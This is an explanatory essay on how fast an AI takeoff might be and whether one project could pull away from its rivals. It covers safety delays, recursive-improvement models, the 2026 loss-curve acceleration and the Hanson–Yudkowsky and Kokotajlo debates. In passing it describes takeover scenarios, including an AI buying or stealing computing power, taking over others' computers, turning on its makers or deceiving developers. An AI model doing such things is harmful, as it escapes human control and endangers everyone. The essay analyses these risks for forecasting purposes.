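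People sometimes summarise the argument as "any delay is fatal", which is true only if the projects are level and *T* is close to zero. When *L* is zero, the careless project wins alone if *d* is greater than *T*, so if *T* is one week, an eight-day delay is fatal but a six-day delay is not. A project with a real lead can spend most of it on safety, even if takeoff is almost instant.

In practice, a project may not know how far ahead it is. Each month of delay then makes defeat more likely, but after a short delay defeat is still far from certain.

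A developer can also lose its lead by publishing its work. This was Alexander's main complaint about OpenAI, which had promised to make its work available to everyone. If Dr. Good publishes the principles of AI and then pauses to test his own system, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on an AI without testing it. Publication or theft would cut *L* to roughly the time it takes to download the plans and run them, which is less time than any serious testing takes.

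Who delays also matters. *alignment tax*, an encyclopedia-style entry on what developers give up to make AI safe, reports Christiano's distinction between getting developers to accept that sacrifice and reducing it. Reducing it shortens *d*, which always helps the careful project. Getting developers to accept it is riskier if only the careful project agrees, because only that project's date slips. If both projects accept the same extra delay, the gap between their dates stays the same. The argument therefore counts against delaying alone, but not against a delay that binds every serious project.

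Overlapping takeoffs don't guarantee several winners. Bostrom described a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leading project six months ahead. People do most of the work for the first nine months, then the AI takes over its own improvement and reaches superintelligence in a fast final stretch of three months. The leader finishes in month 12, before its rival begins the fast stretch in month 15. Bostrom thought the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. The condition above gives the same result if *T* is measured from the start of the fast stretch, because *T* is then three months and the lead is six.

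### How long safety might take

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought safety would add at most a tenth to the programming. By 2017 he had a much larger figure, given in *aligning adds time*. He compared two projects with the same ideas about how to build AI and similar computing power, one careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success and the other cutting every possible corner. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

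On that estimate, if the careless project takes one year, the careful one takes at least 18 months. If the careless project takes four years or longer, the careful one takes at least two years longer. A six-month lead would cover the minimum delay only if the careless project took a year or less.

Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly comparisons with other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code, at a hundred times the usual cost per line. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more checking beforehand. Surgeons would work faster on large plants if they were allowed to kill 10% of them. But several of these comparisons are about money or effort, and a project can often spend more money without finishing later.

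His list of likely precautions is better evidence about time, because many of them have to happen in sequence. The AI waits while a person reviews each major step. Before it acts, its programmers question it at length about what it expects to happen. When something surprises them, they stop and find out why, whereas a careless team tries patches until the program runs again. Hiring more people would not speed up these steps much. But the list is Yudkowsky's guess about how someone would build a system that did not exist, and the 50% is his judgement of what is normal in engineering, not based on measurements.

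Some of these precautions apply after the AI has crossed the threshold. Requiring a person to approve every major step slows the takeoff itself, and may keep slowing the AI for as long as it runs.

### One-time delay and running penalty

A *one-time delay* is extra time that a project spends on safety before it reaches a given capability. A *running penalty* is a lasting loss of performance, speed or money from operating a safe system instead of an unsafe one. If a team tests its AI for eight months and then runs it with no restrictions, it has a one-time delay of eight months and no running penalty. If another team finishes on the same day as its careless rival, but its AI works at half speed because people must approve what it does, that team has only a running penalty.

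Kokotajlo (2020) made a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking how soon a system could be ready compared with its competitors, how much it would cost to build and run, and how well it would do its job. A late system faces a one-time delay, while one that is expensive to run or bad at its job faces an ongoing penalty.

Most real safety measures involve some of each. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, contrasted problems that people solve once with problems that keep coming back as a technology grows more powerful. Fire-resistant materials work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind, while computer security needs new work whenever the underlying systems change. Even a lasting solution can have a small permanent drawback. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but make every message slightly longer. A problem that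 keeps coming back during takeoff could cause a delay at each new level of ability.

On the original premises, when an AI is finished matters far more than how good it is. Kokotajlo imagined two projects in a world where the first AI to reach a certain level improves explosively and gains a decisive strategic advantage. If one project's system is twice as capable as the other's and costs half as much, but takes 100 days longer to build, that project loses. By the same reasoning, a safe AI that is half as capable and twice as expensive as its rival wins if it arrives 100 days earlier, provided it is good enough to start a takeoff.

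This changes which safety methods look attractive. Kokotajlo considered iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AIs to imitate people and then scales them up while trying to keep them aligned with human wishes. He guessed that it could be ready fairly soon but would be expensive and less capable. In a fast takeoff neither drawback would matter much, because the AI could still improve itself explosively, and the first project to come that close could probably raise the extra money, perhaps from a government that took it over. He thought that training advanced AIs to have human values would give a better product but take longer to get right, which suits a slow takeoff. He offered these as quick guesses to illustrate the distinction.

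Before victory, a running penalty matters because it delays takeoff, and enough delay can still lose the race. Suppose the careful project is two months ahead and *T* is one week for its rival. If the careful project's safe AI improves itself at an eighth of the rival's speed, it needs eight weeks and finishes a few days before the rival starts. At a tenth of the speed, it needs ten weeks, and the rival finishes first despite starting later.

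Once a project has won, the performance its AI loses to safety measures hardly matters. The project can run its AI slowly, make it ask permission and forbid it to do most things, because no rivals are left to take advantage. The AI has to be strong enough to keep anyone else from building a dangerous one, but it need not be the best its makers could have built. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky asked only for a "pivotally useful" AI that people had good reason to believe would not kill literally everyone, and he thought even this was too difficult. If the same slow and restricted AI had to compete for decades with others of similar power, it would be at a constant disadvantage, and Kokotajlo thought that in such a world its arrival date would be mostly irrelevant.

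## Whether AI would improve itself in days or over years

The first premise of the argument is that takeoff is fast. Good and Vinge gave reasons why AI might speed up its own development, but no way to work out by how much. Bostrom offered an equation in *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same online reading group as Grace's note on strategic advantage, puts like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

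*Optimisation power* is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

Suppose the system does all the work on itself, and a system twice as intelligent does twice as much work. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra work, and the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence grows without limit within a finite time.

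So the speed of takeoff depends almost entirely on recalcitrance, which the equation doesn't specify. Bostrom thought it might be low for AI, because there might already be far more computers than a new AI needed and a huge amount of text it hadn't read. But an AI can get each of those gains only once, and developers now train their models on vast amounts of text from the start, which leaves less for a later AI to gain by reading.

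The equation also has no unit of intelligence, and the choice of unit can change the answer. A chess player who gains 100 rating points a year improves steadily on the rating scale, but the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, but we can't tell from either one when the player will be good enough to win a particular tournament.

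### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used the term *returns on cognitive reinvestment* for what an AI gains by working on itself. He described three possible worlds, which correspond to different values of the *k* in his comparison with a nuclear pile.

In the first, the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. If performance is the base-2 logarithm of the work put in, 1,024 units of work produce 10 units of performance. Adding those 10 units to the work raises performance to about 10.014, and the next round adds about 0.00002. People might still build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann in this world, but a million of them would achieve little more than one, and hiring humans would be cheaper.

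In the second scenario, the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. This has arguably been true of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested what they made and learned. AIs would gradually take over more of the work and growth would speed up, perhaps enormously, with the gains spread across the whole economy as in Hanson's model.

The third is the "intelligence explosion", in which the first AI to get good returns on self-improvement rapidly upgrades its software and buys or steals more computing power. By the time those gains run out, it is smart enough to design its own proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within days, and use them to build better hardware.

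Yudkowsky warned that these were points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum combined several things that might vary separately. For instance, an AI could get excellent returns from better algorithms but poor returns from more computing power. He proposed that each side write down its assumed return curves precisely enough that historical evidence could prove them wrong.

### Chimpanzees and humans

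Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mostly from evolution. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not need ten times as long. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified", but thought a more careful version reached much the same conclusion.

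The best-known form of the argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Their lineages split only six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as stones for cracking nuts. If such a modest change in design made such a difference, a few improvements and a bit more computing power might also take an AI project from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful.

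Christiano thought this was the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. Evolution selected for whatever helped individuals have more surviving offspring in the short run, and being slightly better at science or technology would not have helped a chimpanzee much. The ability of human groups to outcompete everyone else was largely a side effect. An AI company, by contrast, wants its product to be useful at every stage, so it will make even the chimpanzee-level version as useful as possible, and that version would look nothing like a chimpanzee.

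The record of AI products since then mostly supports him. Developers have sold one model after another that fell well short of a human researcher but was still worth paying for. The comparison with chimpanzees is also a poor guide to time. *Homo sapiens* lived for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built a reactor, and spent most of that time without farming or writing. Much of the eventual gap between humans and chimpanzees came from accumulated knowledge, which took far longer to grow than a fast takeoff allows. An AI could move faster because it can start from everything humans have written down. But its early, weaker versions can start there too, which leaves a smaller jump for the later ones.

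### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018) based his main argument in *Takeoff speeds* on two claims. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI before anyone builds the real one. The second is that the slightly worse version would already change the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

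The same argument applies to self-improvement. Before there is an AI that can double its own ability in a month, there should be a cruder one that takes a year, and before that one that takes several years with a lot of human help. The fast one would therefore arrive in a world that already had many of its predecessors. Christiano admitted that technologies do sometimes improve suddenly, and gave nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but he saw no strong reason to expect AI to resemble them in this respect.

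Christiano also offered a test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten account of the later debate, reports that he predicted a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by around 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling it in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano called this a *slow* takeoff, although it would be by far the fastest growth in history. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

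Christiano's test depends on whether the world changes before the most powerful AI arrives, which is related to but distinct from the first premise, that takeoff lasts days to months. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034, and one AI then went from roughly human level to far beyond it in two weeks, takeoff would be slow by the test but would still satisfy the premise. Conversely, takeoff would be fast by the test if AI improved steadily in laboratories for six years while laws and habits kept it out of most jobs, and the first doubling of output that anyone noticed took one year.

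### What Yudkowsky objected to in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in late 2021, mostly in online chats. Christiano often said that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has its big effects earlier. Yudkowsky thought this wording was misleading, because the effects would come earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expected a slow takeoff generally expected them to be further in the future.

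He also doubted that economic output would give any warning. Regulation slows much of the economy, including housing, medicine and construction. Even if an AI could help build a house in a day, the builders would still have to wait for planning permission. He could therefore easily imagine AI remaining a small part of the economy until shortly before one system became powerful enough to ignore the rules. This objection weakens the test more than Christiano's argument, because weaker AIs could still transform warfare, science or AI research without transforming housing.

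Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that extrapolating smooth trends told you very little about takeoff, because such trends are easier to find in hindsight than to use for prediction. The error that language models make in predicting text had been falling along a smooth curve, but nobody could tell from the curve when a model would be able to write a working program or deceive its developers. A measure can improve steadily while the abilities people care about appear suddenly.

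Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because they had similar expectations for the next few years. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky came out ahead, but giving an event a 16% chance is not the same as predicting it, and the result is at most weak evidence about how AI would behave once it began doing its own research.

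### A model of software feedback

More recent work states the question in a form close to what Yudkowsky asked for. Suppose AI systems do all the research that goes into better AI software, on a fixed stock of computers. Let *S* be the level of the software, measured so that doubling *S* gets twice as much work out of the same computers. Let *R* be all the research done so far. The model assumes that

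*S* = *R*^*r*

and that the AI researchers add to *R* at a rate proportional to *S*. Doubling *S* is like hiring twice as many of them.

The number *r* measures how much software improves as research accumulates. Doubling the total research ever done makes the software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only about 1.6 times as good if *r* is 0.7.

To double *S*, the researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. They also work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

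| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. With *r* at 2, the doublings add up to about 20.5 months, after which *S* would be infinite. Something the model leaves out (at the very least, a limit to how efficient software can be) has to stop the growth before then. When *r* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

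The speed of a takeoff depends as much on how long the first doubling takes as on whether *r* is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes one week, ten doublings take about three weeks with *r* at 2, and about a year with *r* at 0.7. Even a process that slows with each doubling can therefore be very fast if it starts fast enough.

### Estimates of *r* and of the length of takeoff

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that *r* could well be above 1, based on how much software had improved as research on it grew. Davidson and Tom Houlden then gave *r* a central value of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). That range includes both the fizzle and the explosion Yudkowsky described, since each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at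 the bottom of the range and 0.6 times as long at the top.

They also guessed that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. If the software would otherwise take eight months to double, the first doubling would take one month, and with *r* at 1.2, ten doublings would take a little over six months. But research gets harder as software nears its limits, and the model they used allowed for that. They put the chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%.

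Three years of progress in one year would be very fast by ordinary standards. It is harder to say whether it would take AI from human level to far beyond it, because nobody knows how many years of progress at the ordinary pace that would require. On these figures, a takeoff lasting days or weeks, as Yudkowsky and Vinge pictured, is possible but not the most likely result.

Davidson had earlier built a model that also included growth in the supply of computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of that model, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and became significantly superhuman less than a year later. Alexander compared this to the sides of Mount Everest, which are continuous but very steep.

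*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, describes a quicker takeoff. In it, an AI that can outdo the best human programmers appears in March 2027, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. That counts as fast by the definition used here, though it takes months rather than days. The project's later, more detailed model separates the work of coding experiments from the skill of choosing which ones to run, and includes the computing power they use.

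All these estimates start from the point when AI can do the research by itself, or nearly so. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, publishes rough research updates in its *Notes*. In a February 2026 entry, Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In July, Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI led Kwa to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The estimated productivity gain is smaller than the increase in code because writing code is only part of the job.

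In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argued that popular forecasts greatly overstated how close full automation was. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI could complete inside those companies with 80% success. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI, an AI predicted to complete a 100-hour task would therefore complete a real task of only about three hours. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. If Naam is right, the feedback model will start to apply later than the forecasts suggest, but we can infer little from this about what *r* will be when it does.

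### Computing power as a bottleneck

The most common objection to a software explosion is that AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments take a lot of computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers, they would still have to share the same computers, and most of them would be waiting their turn.

A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose research input is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. With computing power fixed, doubling *S* makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less time, and there is no explosion. Doublings would get faster only if *r* were above 2. If extra researchers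 added nothing without more computers for experiments, no value of *r* would be high enough.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace one another, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the simpler one, the two were good substitutes, so more researchers could make up for scarce computing power. The other version accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about the largest models. In that version the two were complements, so scarce computing power held back progress. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to settle which version is right. In another of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether these feedback effects could be strong enough to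 produce self-sustaining acceleration.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that a better researcher gets more out of each experiment. An AI might choose more informative experiments, catch bugs before they waste a week of computer time, or learn from small models what others need large ones to discover. This is why the AI Futures Project's later model treats the choice of experiments as a separate factor. Nobody has yet seen how far an AI could surpass the best human researchers at this, so past data on human laboratories may not help much.

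How fast an AI could improve itself also depends on what the research consists of. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs only 3.7 times. Yudkowsky's seed AI improves itself by rewriting its own code, which was the smaller source of progress over these years. An AI could also improve the data by filtering it or writing more. But the experiment used far less computing power than a leading developer would, so it doesn't show whether the ratio holds for the largest models.

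### The acceleration of 2026

Outsiders could only guess how quickly the leading companies' basic training methods were improving until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's *pretraining loss* since 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that tracking this ability was key to understanding progress in AI, and that developers could use it to agree on shared safety standards.

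A model's loss, or log-perplexity, is calculated from the probability it assigned to each actual next word in a test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of showing a model the words "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss is better.

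OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026), scored about 0.99, where lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives that figure, along with about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability the models assigned to the right answer rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

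METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and would take one year at the new rate. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead. METR later put the speedup at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

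Someone who believed in a software explosion would expect a graph like this, but a company catching up after falling behind would produce the same one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models were almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI got most of its gains from later stages of training. On the forum LessWrong, gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. The company could also use computing power that had built up in the meantime.

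By a rough calculation, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years averages nearly 0.06 a year, which is well over twice the rate before the break but only about a third of the rate after it. Some of the contrast therefore comes from comparing an unusually bad period, the stall, with an unusually good one. 2026 may still have been faster than OpenAI's long-run average for other reasons.

Anthropic's figures fit this reading fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thought Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions worries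 about OpenAI's measurements too: the small amount of test data, a possible problem with a change in how the models split up text, and the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, though the post doubts this last point.

Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. When the trend in loss broke in early 2026, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own showed a matching break. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to reason, and that improving this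 skill can raise test scores when loss hardly changes. When Yudkowsky saw OpenAI's graph, he repeated his 2021 complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Scores on the capability indexes did start rising faster, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The acceleration seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Two straight lines, one for each kind of model, predicted later results best. This looks more like a single switch to a faster pace than the continual upward curve expected from a self-reinforcing process. However, the data were too sparse to rule out several kinds of upward curve.

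nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that began in 2024, went through the same kind of data company by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each was about constant before and after. Many people credited the second speed-up to AI coding assistants, although nobody had explained the first that way, since the assistants of the time weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspected that both had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic had simply adopted it later.

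So AI progress can change pace within months, and a forecaster who had extended OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2025 in a straight line would have been badly wrong about 2026. That weakens any argument for a gradual takeoff that relies on trends staying smooth. But a faster fall in loss over most of a year, across several released models, is far less abrupt than an AI greatly surpassing human ability within a week. It also can't be used to estimate *r*, because people, computing power and AI assistance all changed at once. Pachocki said an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining was possible in the future, perhaps as soon as 2027, and Lorica understands him to expect that AI will contribute to those discoveries. If so, the strongest feedback had not yet begun when OpenAI drew its graph. A better test would be a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research and the stock of computers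 stays the same. If each doubling of software efficiency there took less time than the last, *r* would be high enough to overcome the bottleneck, at least for a while.

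## Whether one project would pull away from the rest

The second premise, that one project goes through takeoff alone, needs its own argument because a fast takeoff would not by itself put one developer far ahead. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this premise on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later collected their posts in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

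They also disagreed about speed, but less than one might expect. Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for economic growth to jump to a hundred or a thousand times its current rate within a century. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still work if takeoff lasted two years instead of one week. For Hanson, "the real sticking point" was *locality*, meaning whether the growth would happen inside one system or across an economy of them.

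### The debate over locality

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked readers what would persuade them to invest.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the public a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing for the first time. Engelbart had understood what computers could do long before most people, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and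 users.

Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how directly a project's output improved the project itself. A computer mouse makes an engineer a little faster but doesn't improve the engineer's brain. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that improving one mind can achieve far more than adding more minds. Four chimpanzees can't do what one human can, even though their combined brain size is at least as large. Similarly, a thousand scientists who divide a field's papers among themselves and talk to one another can't match one scientist who has read all the papers and can connect the ideas in them.

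A project might also suddenly gain much more computing power by renting more computers or taking over other people's. Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times as much might make an AI improve itself only ten times as fast. Even that speedup could push it past the threshold, and every later improvement would run on the larger system.

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky explained why he expected such gains to stay in one place. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it, neither can directly use the other's thoughts, even if both started with identical code. Sharing thoughts is much harder still if the AIs have different designs. AI researchers in 2008 almost never bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system, because it was easier to give the system raw data and let it learn. An AI could also change its own code more easily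 than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. A few big insights might be worth selling, but an AI that could understand one and build it into itself could already do AI research, and Yudkowsky thought takeoff would have started by then.

Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually come in many incompatible styles at first and then converge. Some early cars ran on steam, for instance. Once people find out what works, firms settle on shared standards and compete over small variations, and those who stick with odd designs fall behind. Academics had little reason to make their AIs compatible because they cared more about writing papers than making real products, but companies would try much harder.

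Hanson divided an AI into its *architecture*, meaning its most important and hardest-to-replace features, and its *content*, the many small parts it accumulates. If developers shared an architecture and most progress came from content, the AI industry could grow very fast without one project getting far ahead of the others. To pull away, a project would need a long run of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough", because he estimated that growing from a minor AI to one that could take over the world would take about sixty doublings.

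Yudkowsky's figure was much lower. He guessed that an AI past the critical point would need to improve by a factor of a hundred to a million to reach nanotechnology. Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for that, so the two could have agreed on how many insights there were to find and still disagreed about whether one project would pull away from the rest.

Hanson also thought developers could protect themselves against losing by sharing information or buying shares in one another, so that each would gain something whoever won. This deals with only one of the two dangers he distinguished, that the winners of the race might treat the losers badly. The other was that an AI might turn on its makers, and shares in the company that made it would not protect against that. Yudkowsky argued that even if no AI got far ahead of the other AIs, all of them together could leave humans far behind.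 Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions.

### The debate in hindsight

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw large language models very well. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and developers have since come much closer to this than he thought possible. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans had already worked out, which is roughly what a language model does when it learns from a large share of everything people have written.

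Yudkowsky was right that AIs would be general. He doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research as well as a human but couldn't learn many other jobs. He understood Hanson to expect many specialized AIs instead. Each of the leading models of 2026 writes programs, proves theorems and answers medical questions.

Yudkowsky's predictions about sharing held up less well. Most leading developers use variants of one published design, the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. Some companies also release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on. These are the kind of ready-made knowledge that nobody bought in 2008. Yudkowsky had also thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and had said that if they did, it would count against him to some degree. Fairly smooth progress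 to that level is a reasonable description of what happened.

All this evidence, though, comes from a period when people still directed AI research, before the point at which Yudkowsky expected the strongest compounding.

### From a lead in time to a gap in capability

If progress speeds up, the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability (the amount of work a project's AI can do). If capability doubles every *D* months, a project that is *L* months ahead has an AI 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival's.

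| Time for capability to double | Gap from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a 64-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 6 years |
| 3 months | 4 times | 18 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 6 months |
| 1 week | about 67 million times | 6 weeks |

If the amount of work an AI can do doubles every year, a project six months ahead has a modestly better product. If it doubles every month, the leading project's AI can do 64 times as much work as its rival's, although the rival will reach that level in six months.

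This assumes that the lead stays at six months while progress speeds up. If the leading project instead stays 1.4 times as capable as its rival, its lead shrinks to about two weeks once capability doubles every month. Whether faster progress separates the projects therefore depends on how much the lead shrinks.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would dominate.

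He began with war. He borrowed chess's Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of around 1910. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The same advantage would take a lead of three years if history ran 10 times faster, or about four months if it ran 100 times faster.

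He argued that a project could build such a lead without inventing more than everyone else put together. Every project can use all the public ideas as well as its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and live on money from investors, parent companies or governments. DeepMind was already losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

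Kokotajlo also did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since the same sorts of people would work in the same sorts of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project.

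In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, six months should equal 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years his argument relies on.

He later described a different and more serious mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars speed up on the way onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. Projects that keep all their ideas secret behave the same way. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which he compared to a strong wind pushing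 both cars, its lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

For example, say a project is ten ideas ahead of its rival, and the rival gains ten ideas a year, so the lead is one year. Then research speeds up. The leader now gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and ten secret ones of its own, while the rival gains only the 90 public ones. A year later the leader is 20 ideas ahead, but the rival can now gain 20 ideas in less than three months. The lead in time has shrunk by more than three-quarters, even though the lead in ideas has doubled.

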